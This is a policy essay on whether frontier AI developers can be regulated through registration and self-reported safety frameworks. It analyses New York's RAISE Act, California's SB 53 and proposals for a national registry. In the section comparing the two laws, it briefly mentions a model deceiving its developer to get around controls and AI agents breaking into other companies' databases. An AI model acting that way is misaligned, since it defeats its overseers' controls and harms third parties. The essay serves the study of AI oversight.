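# Whether the registration of frontier AI developers can rest on self-reported safety practices

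## What registration, reporting, checking and licensing each require

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Some American states now require these companies to register with a public office and report how they manage severe risks. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The companies write the reports themselves, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how much a government can rely on them. Some would accept the reports alone, at least for now. Others want someone to check them, want the state to set its own minimum requirements, or think companies should need permission to train or release such models.

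Legislators have identified these developers mainly by the computing power they use to train models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that developers must count later fine-tuning towards that total, and that the heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

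The harms in question are extreme, and the legal term for them is catastrophic risk. One test in California's bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, is whether there is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Other laws cover hiring tools that discriminate. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists model abilities that are warning signs, including deception, weapons development, long-term planning, and skills in biology or hacking that serve attackers as well as defenders.

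A developer's safety framework is its standing plan for handling these risks. In New York, a large developer's framework must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, decides whether to deploy a model, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) and responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. Developers must also publish a safety report, which New York calls a transparency report, before or when they release each new model. The report covers the model's intended uses, its restrictions and, for large developers, the results of the risk assessments. Leading developers already publish much of this in a "system card" or "model card", and the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a card with the right contents satisfies the New York law. Every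 three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their own models inside the company.

### Who receives the information

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, sorts the common proposals for regulating AI into four instruments. It distinguishes disclosure, which gives information to the public, from registration, which gives it to the government.

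| Instrument | What it requires | Does the public see the information? | Does government review or approve? | Does it apply before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers or deployers share information about a system with the public | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | Developers or deployers give regulators information about qualifying systems, sometimes with a ban or penalty for unregistered use | No | To a limited extent | Yes |
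| Licensing | Developers meet set criteria before they develop or deploy certain systems | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing | Auditors verify that a system complies with regulations, best practices or standards | No | Yes | No |

Guha and colleagues call these classifications approximate, and real laws mix them. In New York, developers publish their frameworks but send their summaries on internal use only to the state. There is a case for mixing them. Kolt and colleagues would give details of training runs only to government, because competitors could exploit them, but would share information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts.

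"Registration" and "audit" can each refer to two separate activities. Most registration proposals that Guha and colleagues reviewed would have developers file details of a model's architecture, size and training data, so "registration" covers both an entry in a register and an accompanying report. A state can require the entry without the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for both verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its practices against standards, though an auditor could do one without the other.

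### One claim through six steps

Suppose a developer writes this in its safety framework: "We test every model for help with biological weapons before staff use it." Outsiders can try a released model, but they cannot tell what the company did before its own employees used it. Internal use also matters for safety because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

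The company could have written that sentence without running the test, or after running a bad one. It could also have run a good test, got an alarming result and let the staff use the model anyway, in which case the sentence is true.

A developer can register without making the claim. The New York statute, as published by the New York State Senate, requires the addresses of the company's main office and each office in the state, the names of anyone who owns five percent or more of a privately held developer, and people to contact. None of this concerns biology. The information is still useful because it lets officials know which developer to contact when an incident report arrives. Guha and colleagues see a register chiefly as the filing system on which other rules depend.

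A duty to report gives the regulator the company's own statement that it tests its models. How far this helps depends on what else the company has to hand over. Kolt and colleagues would ask for the results of safety evaluations together with the underlying code and data, and an official who holds the code could have someone run the test again. An official who holds only the statement can do little except read it closely, and its wording is loose. It is unclear whether "every model" includes a fine-tuned version of last month's model, or whether "staff" includes the engineers who try out a half-trained model. A company could interpret both terms in its own favour and still believe it was being honest. The statement does commit the company in writing, and the company may face liability if it is false, though Guha and colleagues add that this deters companies only where the regulator spends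 money on investigating.

Next, an official checks the filing for completeness by looking for each required item. The invented claim passes because the filing has a passage on biological weapons under the right heading, and this check doesn't establish whether anyone ran the test. A developer that left biology out, or filed nothing, would not pass. Regulators have failed even at this seemingly clerical task. In a sample of clinical trials that Guha and colleagues cite, almost 55% breached federal reporting rules, although late reporting could cost sponsors thousands of dollars a day. In New York, an official will also have to decide how to treat redactions, which a developer may make in its transparency report to protect trade secrets or security if it justifies them and keeps records.

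An accuracy check tests whether a company's filing is true. An inspector or auditor would ask for the testing logs, compare the date of each biological test with the date on which the first employee got access to that model, and talk to the people who ran the tests. This catches a missing test, a test run a week late or a model version that was overlooked. Without such checks, the accuracy of the filings depends on the companies' honesty and care. Guha and colleagues cite food labels as a warning. With random sampling of labels in decline, the federal Government Accountability Office concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

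Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and judge that the upper two are not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest can they rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. So when a regulator says it has verified the claim about biological tests, readers need to know how and when it did so.

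Even if the logs are in order, the test may be too weak to reveal what the model can do. For example, a company might pose fifty textbook questions, find that the model refuses to answer them, and conclude that it cannot help. Someone who later trains the refusals away, or connects the model to better tools, may get much more help from it. Guha and colleagues note more generally that fine-tuning, better prompting and added software can raise a model's capabilities after its developer has measured them. A quality check must therefore establish whether the test would have found the danger if it existed. This requires people who understand the biology and model testing, and who are free to conclude that the company picked the wrong test. Brundage and colleagues accordingly want auditors to choose their own metrics and criteria.

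The auditors also need standards to measure against, and Brundage and colleagues name the company's own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. Where no regulation applies, the only standards left are the two that the industry made for itself. A practice can meet both and still fall short of what the public would want.

Now suppose the test is a good one and shows that the model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen. The company discusses the result, decides that its employees are trustworthy and opens the model to all of them. It has kept its promise, which was only to test the model. Only a substantive standard, meaning a rule set by someone other than the developer, covers this case. For example, the rule might bar employees from using a model with such a result until certain safeguards are in place. The regulator could then find that the company broke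 a rule, rather than only describe and criticise what it did. The standard may still be too lenient or out of date, and a breach may come to light only after hundreds of people have used the model.

A developer's own framework can contain a rule of that sort, and a legislature can require the developer to follow it. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, California's bill requires large developers to "write, implement, and comply with" a framework. Compliance is then a legal duty, but the developer chooses most of what the framework requires.

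Legislatures need not take these steps in order. A state could set a substantive standard, such as a strict minimum for biological testing, and still rely on each developer's unchecked self-certification that it meets the standard.

### The power to refuse

Guha and colleagues describe a licence as authorisation for an activity that is otherwise illegal. A developer can go ahead under an ordinary standard, and officials have to discover and prove any breach. A licence requires the developer to wait for the authority's approval, so an unanswered question about the biological test delays the company rather than the regulator. Guha and colleagues say that review and deliberation usually come before a licence, whereas they liken registration to a "check-the-box activity".

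A licence does not guarantee that the other six steps have been taken. An authority could grant one on the developer's statement alone, without checking anything. It could also have excellent information but no criteria for deciding when to refuse a licence. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief by the same group of scholars, lists clear eligibility criteria or standards among the needs of a licensing regime, and doubts that a government could have them ready quickly.

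A licence to release a model would also come too late for the invented claim, because staff would have been using the model for weeks or months before the company applied. An authority concerned with internal use would have to step in earlier, before training or before any employee uses the model. Some proposals call for this, out of concern that thieves might steal a model before its release or that a company might never release it widely.

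A law can use the word "registration" for what is effectively licensing. American pesticide makers have to "register" their products, and the Environmental Protection Agency decides on each registration after weighing the costs and benefits of the pesticide's use. Whether a scheme for frontier developers is registration or licensing likewise depends on whether the office that receives the form can refuse it.

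### What would count as regulating

A regulator that "monitors developers' self-reports" may only check that the filings are complete and store them, or it may also compare them with logs and interviews. In the first case, officials know what each company claims; in the second, they also have some idea of what it did. Neither requires them to judge whether that was enough. New York could end up with either kind of monitoring. A new centre at Binghamton University will work with the state to review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but "review" could mean checking for missing items or closely examining the biology.

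The dispute is whether a regulator that only receives and reads self-reports is regulating and, if not, which further steps it must take. Resolving it requires a definition of "a real regulatory system" that does not assume the answer. A modest definition would require that someone able to act knows the relevant facts, that the developer has a duty it cannot drop at will, and that the developer faces some consequence for breaching that duty.

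By that measure, registration with reporting is a real system for getting documents filed. Filing is compulsory, officials can see who has filed, and in New York the penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is much less clear that the system keeps untested models away from staff. Without an accuracy check, the regulator does not know whether the tests took place. Even with that check, if there is no standard, the developer might lawfully remove the testing commitment from next year's framework and stop testing.

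The three conditions can be met without the government doing everything itself. Outside auditors could hold the knowledge, and customers or courts could penalize a breach. Guha and colleagues note that financial disclosure in the United States may owe much of its success to shareholders who can sue over false statements and analysts who explain the filings to everyone else. But someone has to be able to use what the developer reports. Kolt and colleagues ask that the government bodies receiving the information have the technical competence to understand it, the security to protect it, the authority and resources to respond to it, and enough independence to do so impartially. An office without a biologist could receive the full results of the biological test, including code and data, and learn little from them.

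## The view that registration with disclosure is enough for now

Some scholars argue that because governments know too little about frontier AI, they should start with a register and leave safety rules for later. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called for a confidential national register of the most capable models. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. Under their plan, a developer would tell a secure government office what it had built and what it knew about it, but would not have to run any test or meet any standard. Hadfield (2026) makes the case at greater length in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*.

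Hadfield argues that governments need to see what AI companies are doing before they can regulate it, and that they mostly see what the companies choose to show them. She borrows the term "legibility" from James Scott, who argued that modern states depend on making people and property visible to officials. Rulers imposed surnames and mapped land plots partly to collect taxes. She says AI was legible enough until late 2022, because it usually came inside a product with a known purpose and owner, such as a bank's system for deciding who gets a loan. A general-purpose model has no single use for a regulator to start from.

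Outsiders also have trouble studying such a model. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it using publicly known physics, but frontier models cost too much for universities to reproduce, their developers keep the methods secret, and no established science predicts what a larger model will be able to do. Prominent researchers also disagree about whether the danger is real. Hadfield notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing prize with them, finds the idea ridiculous. Officials could open a register without first deciding who is right. For the same reason, Hadfield and her co-authors proposed a threshold just above GPT-4, then the leading model. They chose it to mark the limit of the state's knowledge and did not claim that danger began there.

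They left out standards because they doubted that anyone could write good ones yet. Drug regulators know which risks to look for and how to run a clinical trial, but red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is still largely improvised and changes with each generation of models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required developers to report red-teaming results but did not specify which tests to run. Hadfield says such gaps exist because governments lack the science to fill them. Hadfield and colleagues also point out that existing statutes already forbid many of the worst uses of these models, and that a register would help officials enforce export controls and the ban on biological weapons.

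### What developers would file

Hadfield would have developers report how much computing power and data they used in training, the nature and sources of that data, and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model). They would also report what tests they had run and what they knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The company would keep the model itself, and only the government would see the filing, much as a tax office sees a firm's accounts. As a side benefit, Hadfield expects reporting to make companies keep track of what they are building.

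A fuller design came a year after the first proposal from McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, with Hadfield among the authors. They suggested that a model should qualify if it passed any one of these thresholds:

| What the registry would measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 10^26 operations |
| Training data | 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
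| Parameters active while the model runs | 10^12 |
| Computing power, for models trained mainly on data from a dangerous field or shown to lower the barrier to entry there | 10^23 operations |

The dangerous fields include biology, chemical weapons and hacking. The numbers excluded every model released before January 2024, so developers would have little paperwork to catch up on.

Developers would register a model before its public release. McKernon and colleagues considered and rejected an earlier deadline, because early figures would be unreliable and many experimental models are never released. They concede that a model can do harm before release if the developer loses control of it in testing or someone steals it. The developer would then confirm or update its entry twice a year after registration. Related models could share an entry, but a new version would need a full filing if it exceeded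 its predecessors by, for example, 20 percent in size, training compute or data.

The filing McKernon and colleagues propose would cover more than Hadfield's list. A developer would describe how it protects the model's weights and what it monitors after release, including the warning signs that trigger a response. It would also submit the methods and results of its evaluations, question by question where possible, and any successful attempts by red-teamers to get around the safeguards. McKernon and colleagues would not prescribe a single evaluation, and they would not ask where the data centres are, since a leak could help a saboteur.

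### Penalties, buyers and the off-switch

A developer that files a false or incomplete report faces a penalty, which Hadfield and colleagues say should at least include removal from the register. McKernon and colleagues would add fines set as a share of annual turnover, because a fixed sum large enough to matter to a leading AI company would ruin a small academic team.

Buyers would also have a duty to check that a model is registered if it needs to be. A phone maker that wanted to build a model into its handsets would look it up on a public page, which would show whether the developer had registered it and almost nothing else. If the phone maker used a model that should have been registered and wasn't, it would also face a fine. Employers already have to check that new workers may legally work in the country, and banks have to check who their customers are. McKernon and colleagues expect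 the duty to work best between businesses, and they doubt that prosecuting ordinary users would be worth the money. Hadfield adds that the duty would affect foreign developers too, because they need customers in the country.

Once buyers have to check a model's registration, officials can stop sales by changing its status. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and suggests that a customer's software might check the registration every time it sends the model a request. In her example, a developer reports a dangerous capability that its competitors have not yet tested for. The office could then suspend a registration and quickly halt deployment.

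Under this design, the state wouldn't have to search for unregistered models by itself, because thousands of companies would have a reason to refuse them. A rich developer can treat a fine as a business expense, but it would find the loss of every corporate customer much harder to absorb.

### Where a standard comes in

The 2023 article would let officials remove a model whose developer files an inadequate or deceptive report, without having to judge whether the model is dangerous. The suspension that Hadfield describes in 2026 applies when officials detect "significant enough risks", which requires a judgment about what is significant enough. For example, if a developer reports that its model gives a novice some help with a pathogen, the office must decide how much help is too much and what to compare it with.

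In a separate plan for licensed private regulators, Hadfield suggests that government could require that a model not raise the risk of a bioweapon above the risk from existing tools without AI. A registration office could use that requirement as its test for suspension, but it would then be applying a substantive standard, which the register was supposed to avoid.

A defender could say that nobody knows enough to write a rule in advance, so officials should judge each emergency on its facts. That may well be wiser than a bad rule. But a developer could not know beforehand what would get its model suspended, and the office would hold the main power of a licensing authority, except that it would grant permission automatically and withdraw it later. McKernon and colleagues want a register without licensing, and they describe licensing as including a way to take a product off the market when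 it fails to meet the requirements. The power to suspend a model comes close to that description.

The switch also creates a bad incentive, because a developer has to report what it knows but does not have to find anything out. A developer that runs a serious biological test and gets an alarming result may lose its customers, while one that never runs the test can truthfully report that it knows of no danger. The official would at least see from the filing that the test was missing, and could see whether other developers had left it out too, which is more than most governments could learn otherwise. But under the proposal, the official could not order the test. This is a deeper problem than the vagueness of "significant enough", because officials could define that phrase more precisely with experience, whereas a company that expects to be punished for bad news has a lasting reason to avoid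 finding any.

The switch works through customers, so it would not stop a developer's own employees from using a suspended model. It would also do little about a model whose weights the developer has published. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that once people have copied such a model, no one can cut off access at a single point.

### Who would notice a false filing

The phone maker's check confirms that the model is on the register but doesn't show whether the developer told the truth, and only the government has the filing. McKernon and colleagues admit that a register may be inaccurate unless developers face consequences, but they can't be penalized for a falsehood until someone finds it.

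Officials could catch some errors from the filing alone, because its numbers depend on each other. As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. A developer that reports 500 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens should therefore have used about 6 × 10^25 operations. If it reports five times as many, the rest may have gone into later reinforcement learning, or one of the figures may be wrong, and officials could ask which. They can't use this kind of arithmetic to check a statement such as "we tested the model for help with biological weapons and found nothing of concern."

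McKernon and colleagues cite as one precedent for heavy fines the $4.3 billion that Volkswagen paid after installing software to cheat emissions tests. But cars are among the products that Hadfield says researchers can buy and take apart, which they can't do with a developer's internal testing records. Other precedents in the 2024 design include inspections. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must register, and officials inspect them to confirm what they disclose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly inspects manufacturers of products that contain nuclear material. McKernon and colleagues adopt the registers from these schemes but not the inspections, and mention audits only as something governments might eventually add.

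The register would be better at finding developers who stay off it than at checking the claims of those who sign up. Hadfield and colleagues expect that most developers who comply will mean no harm, so the police could focus on those who refuse to register. That is a sensible way to find an unknown group training a powerful model in secret, but it does much less about a famous company that registers on time and makes a weak test sound stronger than it is.

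Such a company might even gain from registering. McKernon and colleagues would let it display a logo or digital certificate, which they compare to the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site. Customers could easily take the logo to mean that the government had found the model safe, when the company had only filed a report. McKernon and colleagues warn of a similar risk, "safety-washing", where the public trusts a model because of tests that were too weak to find its dangers.

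### The register as a first layer

Supporters of the register can fairly reply to much of this that they never offered it as a complete system. McKernon and colleagues say its main purpose is to support future regulation, and Hadfield calls it a "seed crystal" for whatever agencies turn out to be necessary. Specialists who read every developer's evaluations twice a year would learn which tests several companies use and which of them find anything. They could then propose a common test with some idea of what it would cost and what it would miss. McKernon and colleagues want the government to run the register itself so that it acquires this expertise instead of contractors. They would also make better evaluations a condition of registration once researchers have developed and vetted them.

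The reply is convincing about the order of the steps but leaves open when the second should begin. The scheme gives nobody the job of deciding when an evaluation is good enough to require. Developers who prefer the lighter regime can argue every year, perhaps correctly, that the science is immature. In 2024 McKernon and colleagues were optimistic that evaluations would improve within a few years, so "for now" should have an end. A legislature could set a date on which the office must either propose a standard or publicly explain why it can't.

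Hadfield found no registration regime specifically for AI in the United States, though she noted that China had them for algorithms and chatbots. New York has since opened one, but it differs from her 2024 design. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires large developers to disclose their ownership and contacts, but not their compute, data or tests. It puts no duty on buyers and creates no power to suspend a registration. It applies at an earlier stage than Hadfield's design, however, because a large developer may not even develop a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a developer "large", although other penalties may be added.

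Three signs would help show whether a second layer is coming. The first is whether the office has the legal power to write new rules, and the act published by the New York State Senate contains a section on rulemaking authority. The second is whether the office employs people who can judge a test. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the office made its first full-time hire, a deputy director, in September 2026, with more staff to follow. The third is whether the experts can see the confidential material. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the Binghamton centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. If so, its scientists will learn little from the private filings on which Hadfield's argument depends.

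The office must also publish an annual report with its observations on model safety and any changes it recommends to the law. If the first report only counts incidents and filings, the state will have learned very little from the register. It would be a much better sign if the office used the report to compare how different developers test for the same danger and to recommend which of those tests the law should require.

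## The view that developers should be held to their own published safety plans

California and New York let each large developer write its own safety plan and legally require the developer to follow it. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles are "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" After vetoing SB 1047, a much broader bill on catastrophic risk, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for a new approach. They reported in June 2025, and California enacted SB 53, its law on safety frameworks, by the end of September.

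Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave the public open to serious harm. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so California lets them design their own practices and has them disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims and use what they learn to write later laws.

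A developer that discovers its biological test misses a dangerous skill can change the test the same week, whereas a test written into a statute would stay in use until legislators amended it. A company also can't easily tell a court that a rule it wrote itself was impossible to follow. Hadfield's confidential register would only have required developers to tell officials what they knew. SB 53 requires them to publish their plans and carry them out.

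Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since gone to work for developers. Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the proposal for a national register, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the California office that receives developers' reports under SB 53. These moves are relevant because the report argues for trusting developers, though they don't make its argument wrong. Anthropic also supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

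### What the two laws require

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to test a frontier model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The amended act dropped the testing requirement and adopted much of the wording of California's SB 53. The table compares the two laws, using the statutory texts from the New York State Senate and from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

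| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Safety framework | Describes how a large developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
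| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing the incident or having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
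| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years, plus a fee |

Both laws cover a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. How much the developer must disclose depends on whether its revenue exceeds $500 million. Smaller developers must publish a transparency report that gives, for example, a new model's release date, languages and intended uses, but need not mention any safety test. They must also report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the million-dollar fines apply only to large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue could breach these duties without facing those fines.

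A large developer's framework determines much of what the developer later has to report. The developer's transparency reports summarize the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, and its summaries on internal use cover "any assessment" of the risk from that use. If the framework does not call for a biological test before staff use a model, and the company never runs one, the company has no result to summarize and has broken neither reporting duty.

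The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrower than one might expect from the short deadlines. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

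An AI agent that breaks into another company's database without injuring anyone could fall outside this definition. California's legislators had narrowed parts of it to cases of actual harm in response to opposition to the bill. Singer and colleagues list unauthorized access to external databases among the problems already documented, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. According to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), the few states that have acted or are considering action over intrusions by AI agents have generally relied on consumer protection law.

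If a large developer puts the earlier invented claim about biological tests in its framework and then gives staff an untested model, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue for a fine. If the company also announces that it followed the framework, it commits a separate violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The good-faith exception applies only to statements. If an engineer honestly forgets to test a fine-tuned version, the company has still departed from its framework. A precise promise therefore exposes a developer to more liability than a vague one, and the developer's lawyers might well prefer "we aim to test significant models at appropriate times." New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail," which gives its attorney general some grounds to object to that sentence, but California's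 law does not contain the phrase.

Only the attorney general can bring these cases. Neither act lets private parties, such as shareholders, sue a developer for breaking its safety framework.

### What registration adds in New York

Large developers in New York register by filing a disclosure statement. A company must give its offices, owners and contacts, and every name under which it does business. A privately held company lists anyone who held five percent or more of it in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only holders of at least 50 percent, so its list will often be empty. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

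The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the scheme. Its deputy director, Marc Gilman, hired in September, was formerly the top lawyer at Theta Lake, a security and compliance company, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*. Large developers pay for the scheme in proportional shares, although the act sets no amount. Finance.ua puts the state's budget for carrying out the act at $10.4 million. If that figure is right and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay about $2.1 million, roughly twice the maximum fine for a first violation.

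The act contains no step at which DIGIT approves or rejects a large developer, though it looks a little like a licensing law because the developer needs a current statement before it can work on a frontier model in New York. DIGIT could presumably send back a statement with blank fields, since it must contain "all the information required by the office". But nothing in the act allows DIGIT to reject a developer because its safety plan is poor or its last model was dangerous.

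The filing doesn't include the developer's safety framework. The act mentions sending frameworks to DIGIT as an extra requirement the office may consider, which implies that a developer otherwise only has to publish its framework on its own website.

The act also gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a company, demand its testing logs or question its staff. Each developer must name a contact responsible for "receiving inquiries", but the act does not say that this person has to answer them. Officials must review the incident reports that developers send in, but the act does not require them to review the frameworks or the summaries on internal use.

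Other laws may fill part of this gap. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* points out that the attorney general has broad civil enforcement powers outside the RAISE Act. Once she sues, a court can order a company to hand over documents, but she needs some reason to suspect a breach before she begins.

DIGIT has more power to require disclosure than to require safety measures. It may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could probably make every large developer disclose whether and how it tested a model for biological weapons before staff used it. It is much less clear that DIGIT could require the test itself, because the act leaves the content of the safety framework to the developer. DIGIT might try to require it indirectly by defining "in detail" so strictly that a framework without the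 test would seem insufficiently detailed. A developer could answer that a duty to describe its practices does not oblige it to adopt new ones, and that seems the better reading of the text.

California's office has even less room to make rules. SB 53 lets it adopt only regulations that would allow developers to meet an equivalent federal rule on incidents instead of the state's. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of who is covered, but the legislature would have to enact them.

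Hochul has suggested that New York could go further and require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The amended act does not provide for such requirements, so she would probably need a new law.

### Who would find a broken promise

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in 2025 that nobody routinely checks whether developers comply. The text of SB 53 supports the objection, since it gives no official an express right to see even a test log. Singer and colleagues, by contrast, write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims".

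An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to the California State Assembly. Legislators were following the expert group's advice on third-party assessment, and they delayed the audits until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow. Audits were the most obvious way to verify compliance, but by September 2025 legislators had removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns. Developers must still say how they use outside evaluators and how involved those evaluators were with each model, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. Illinois's law, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits.

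Defenders of SB 53 can reply that employees will expose violations. The law protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they go to the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about each report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This heavy burden should discourage executives from punishing employees who report. But the protections no longer cover contractors, who may include outside testers.

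The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's attorney general, Letitia James, opened a confidential portal in September 2026 and invited workers at AI companies to use it. In November she created a unit to lead enforcement of the act. The unit will also supply technical expertise to investigations across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500 reported on 27 November that the unit was still hiring lawyers.

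These arrangements work best against deliberate deception. An engineer who knows that her company skipped the biological test can report it, and her managers know she can. The arrangements help little when nobody notices the mistake. If a team forgets that last month's fine-tuned model needed a new test, a whistleblower has nothing to report, although an auditor with access to the logs might soon find the gap.

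Even after a tip, investigators may struggle to prove what happened. Both laws require developers to keep for five years any information they redact from published documents, but neither contains a general duty to keep testing records. The National Law Review advises developers to preserve their evaluations and approvals anyway. Careful companies will probably do so, but they are less likely than careless ones to have something to hide.

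The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, the Binghamton centre that is to help review frameworks, is another possible checker. Donors gave $30 million towards it and the state added $25 million, according to SUNY (2026), the state university system. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reports that it will bring together 80 experts and use the computers of Empire AI, a research consortium. Its interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that researchers there will examine whether AI systems can be manipulated or produce dangerous results.

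People with these skills could check some claims very well. If a developer reported that its released model gave no useful help with a pathogen, the centre could test the model and show if that was wrong. It could also point out that a framework relies on a poor test. But the RAISE Act gives it no right to see unreleased models or internal records, so it couldn't find out on its own whether a company's staff used a model before the biological test.

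### When a developer promises less

Even a perfect check would show only that a developer had followed its own framework, which it can change. Both laws require a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but neither requires an official to accept the justification. A company could drop its biological test on 1 March and tell the public on 30 March, and neither law specifies which version binds it in between.

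The laws do limit how far a developer can weaken its plan, because they require a framework that covers all ten subjects. But according to the California committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could comply by explaining that it takes very few precautions. New York's "in detail" requirement would make the explanation longer but would not improve the precautions.

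Anthropic's experience shows how a company can weaken a promise without breaching the law. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

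Lawyers could disagree about whether SB 53 covered the old pledge. Anthropic had designated a different document as its framework under the law, which suggests that the pledge was never legally binding. But the statute defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, and a prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy also fits that definition. This would hardly change the outcome, because a company can drop a pledge even from its legal framework once it publishes a justification. The ban on misleading statements would apply if Anthropic claimed to keep a pledge it had abandoned, but not if it abandoned the pledge openly.

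A company may publish a second, voluntary document in good faith, because it wants to promise more than the law demands without risking a fine each time it falls short. The public is better off with an ambitious voluntary policy than with none. But readers can mistake the better-known document for the enforceable one. Customers who had read about the pause pledge and then heard that California made developers follow their safety plans could easily have believed that the state would enforce the pledge.

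Defenders have a good argument for letting developers withdraw promises. A company that could never take one back would promise very little, and it would be stuck with tests that later research showed to be useless. This is a reason to allow changes, but not to let developers justify them afterwards. A legislature could require developers to publish their justification a month before a change, with an exception for urgent improvements. Outsiders could then object while the old promise still applied.

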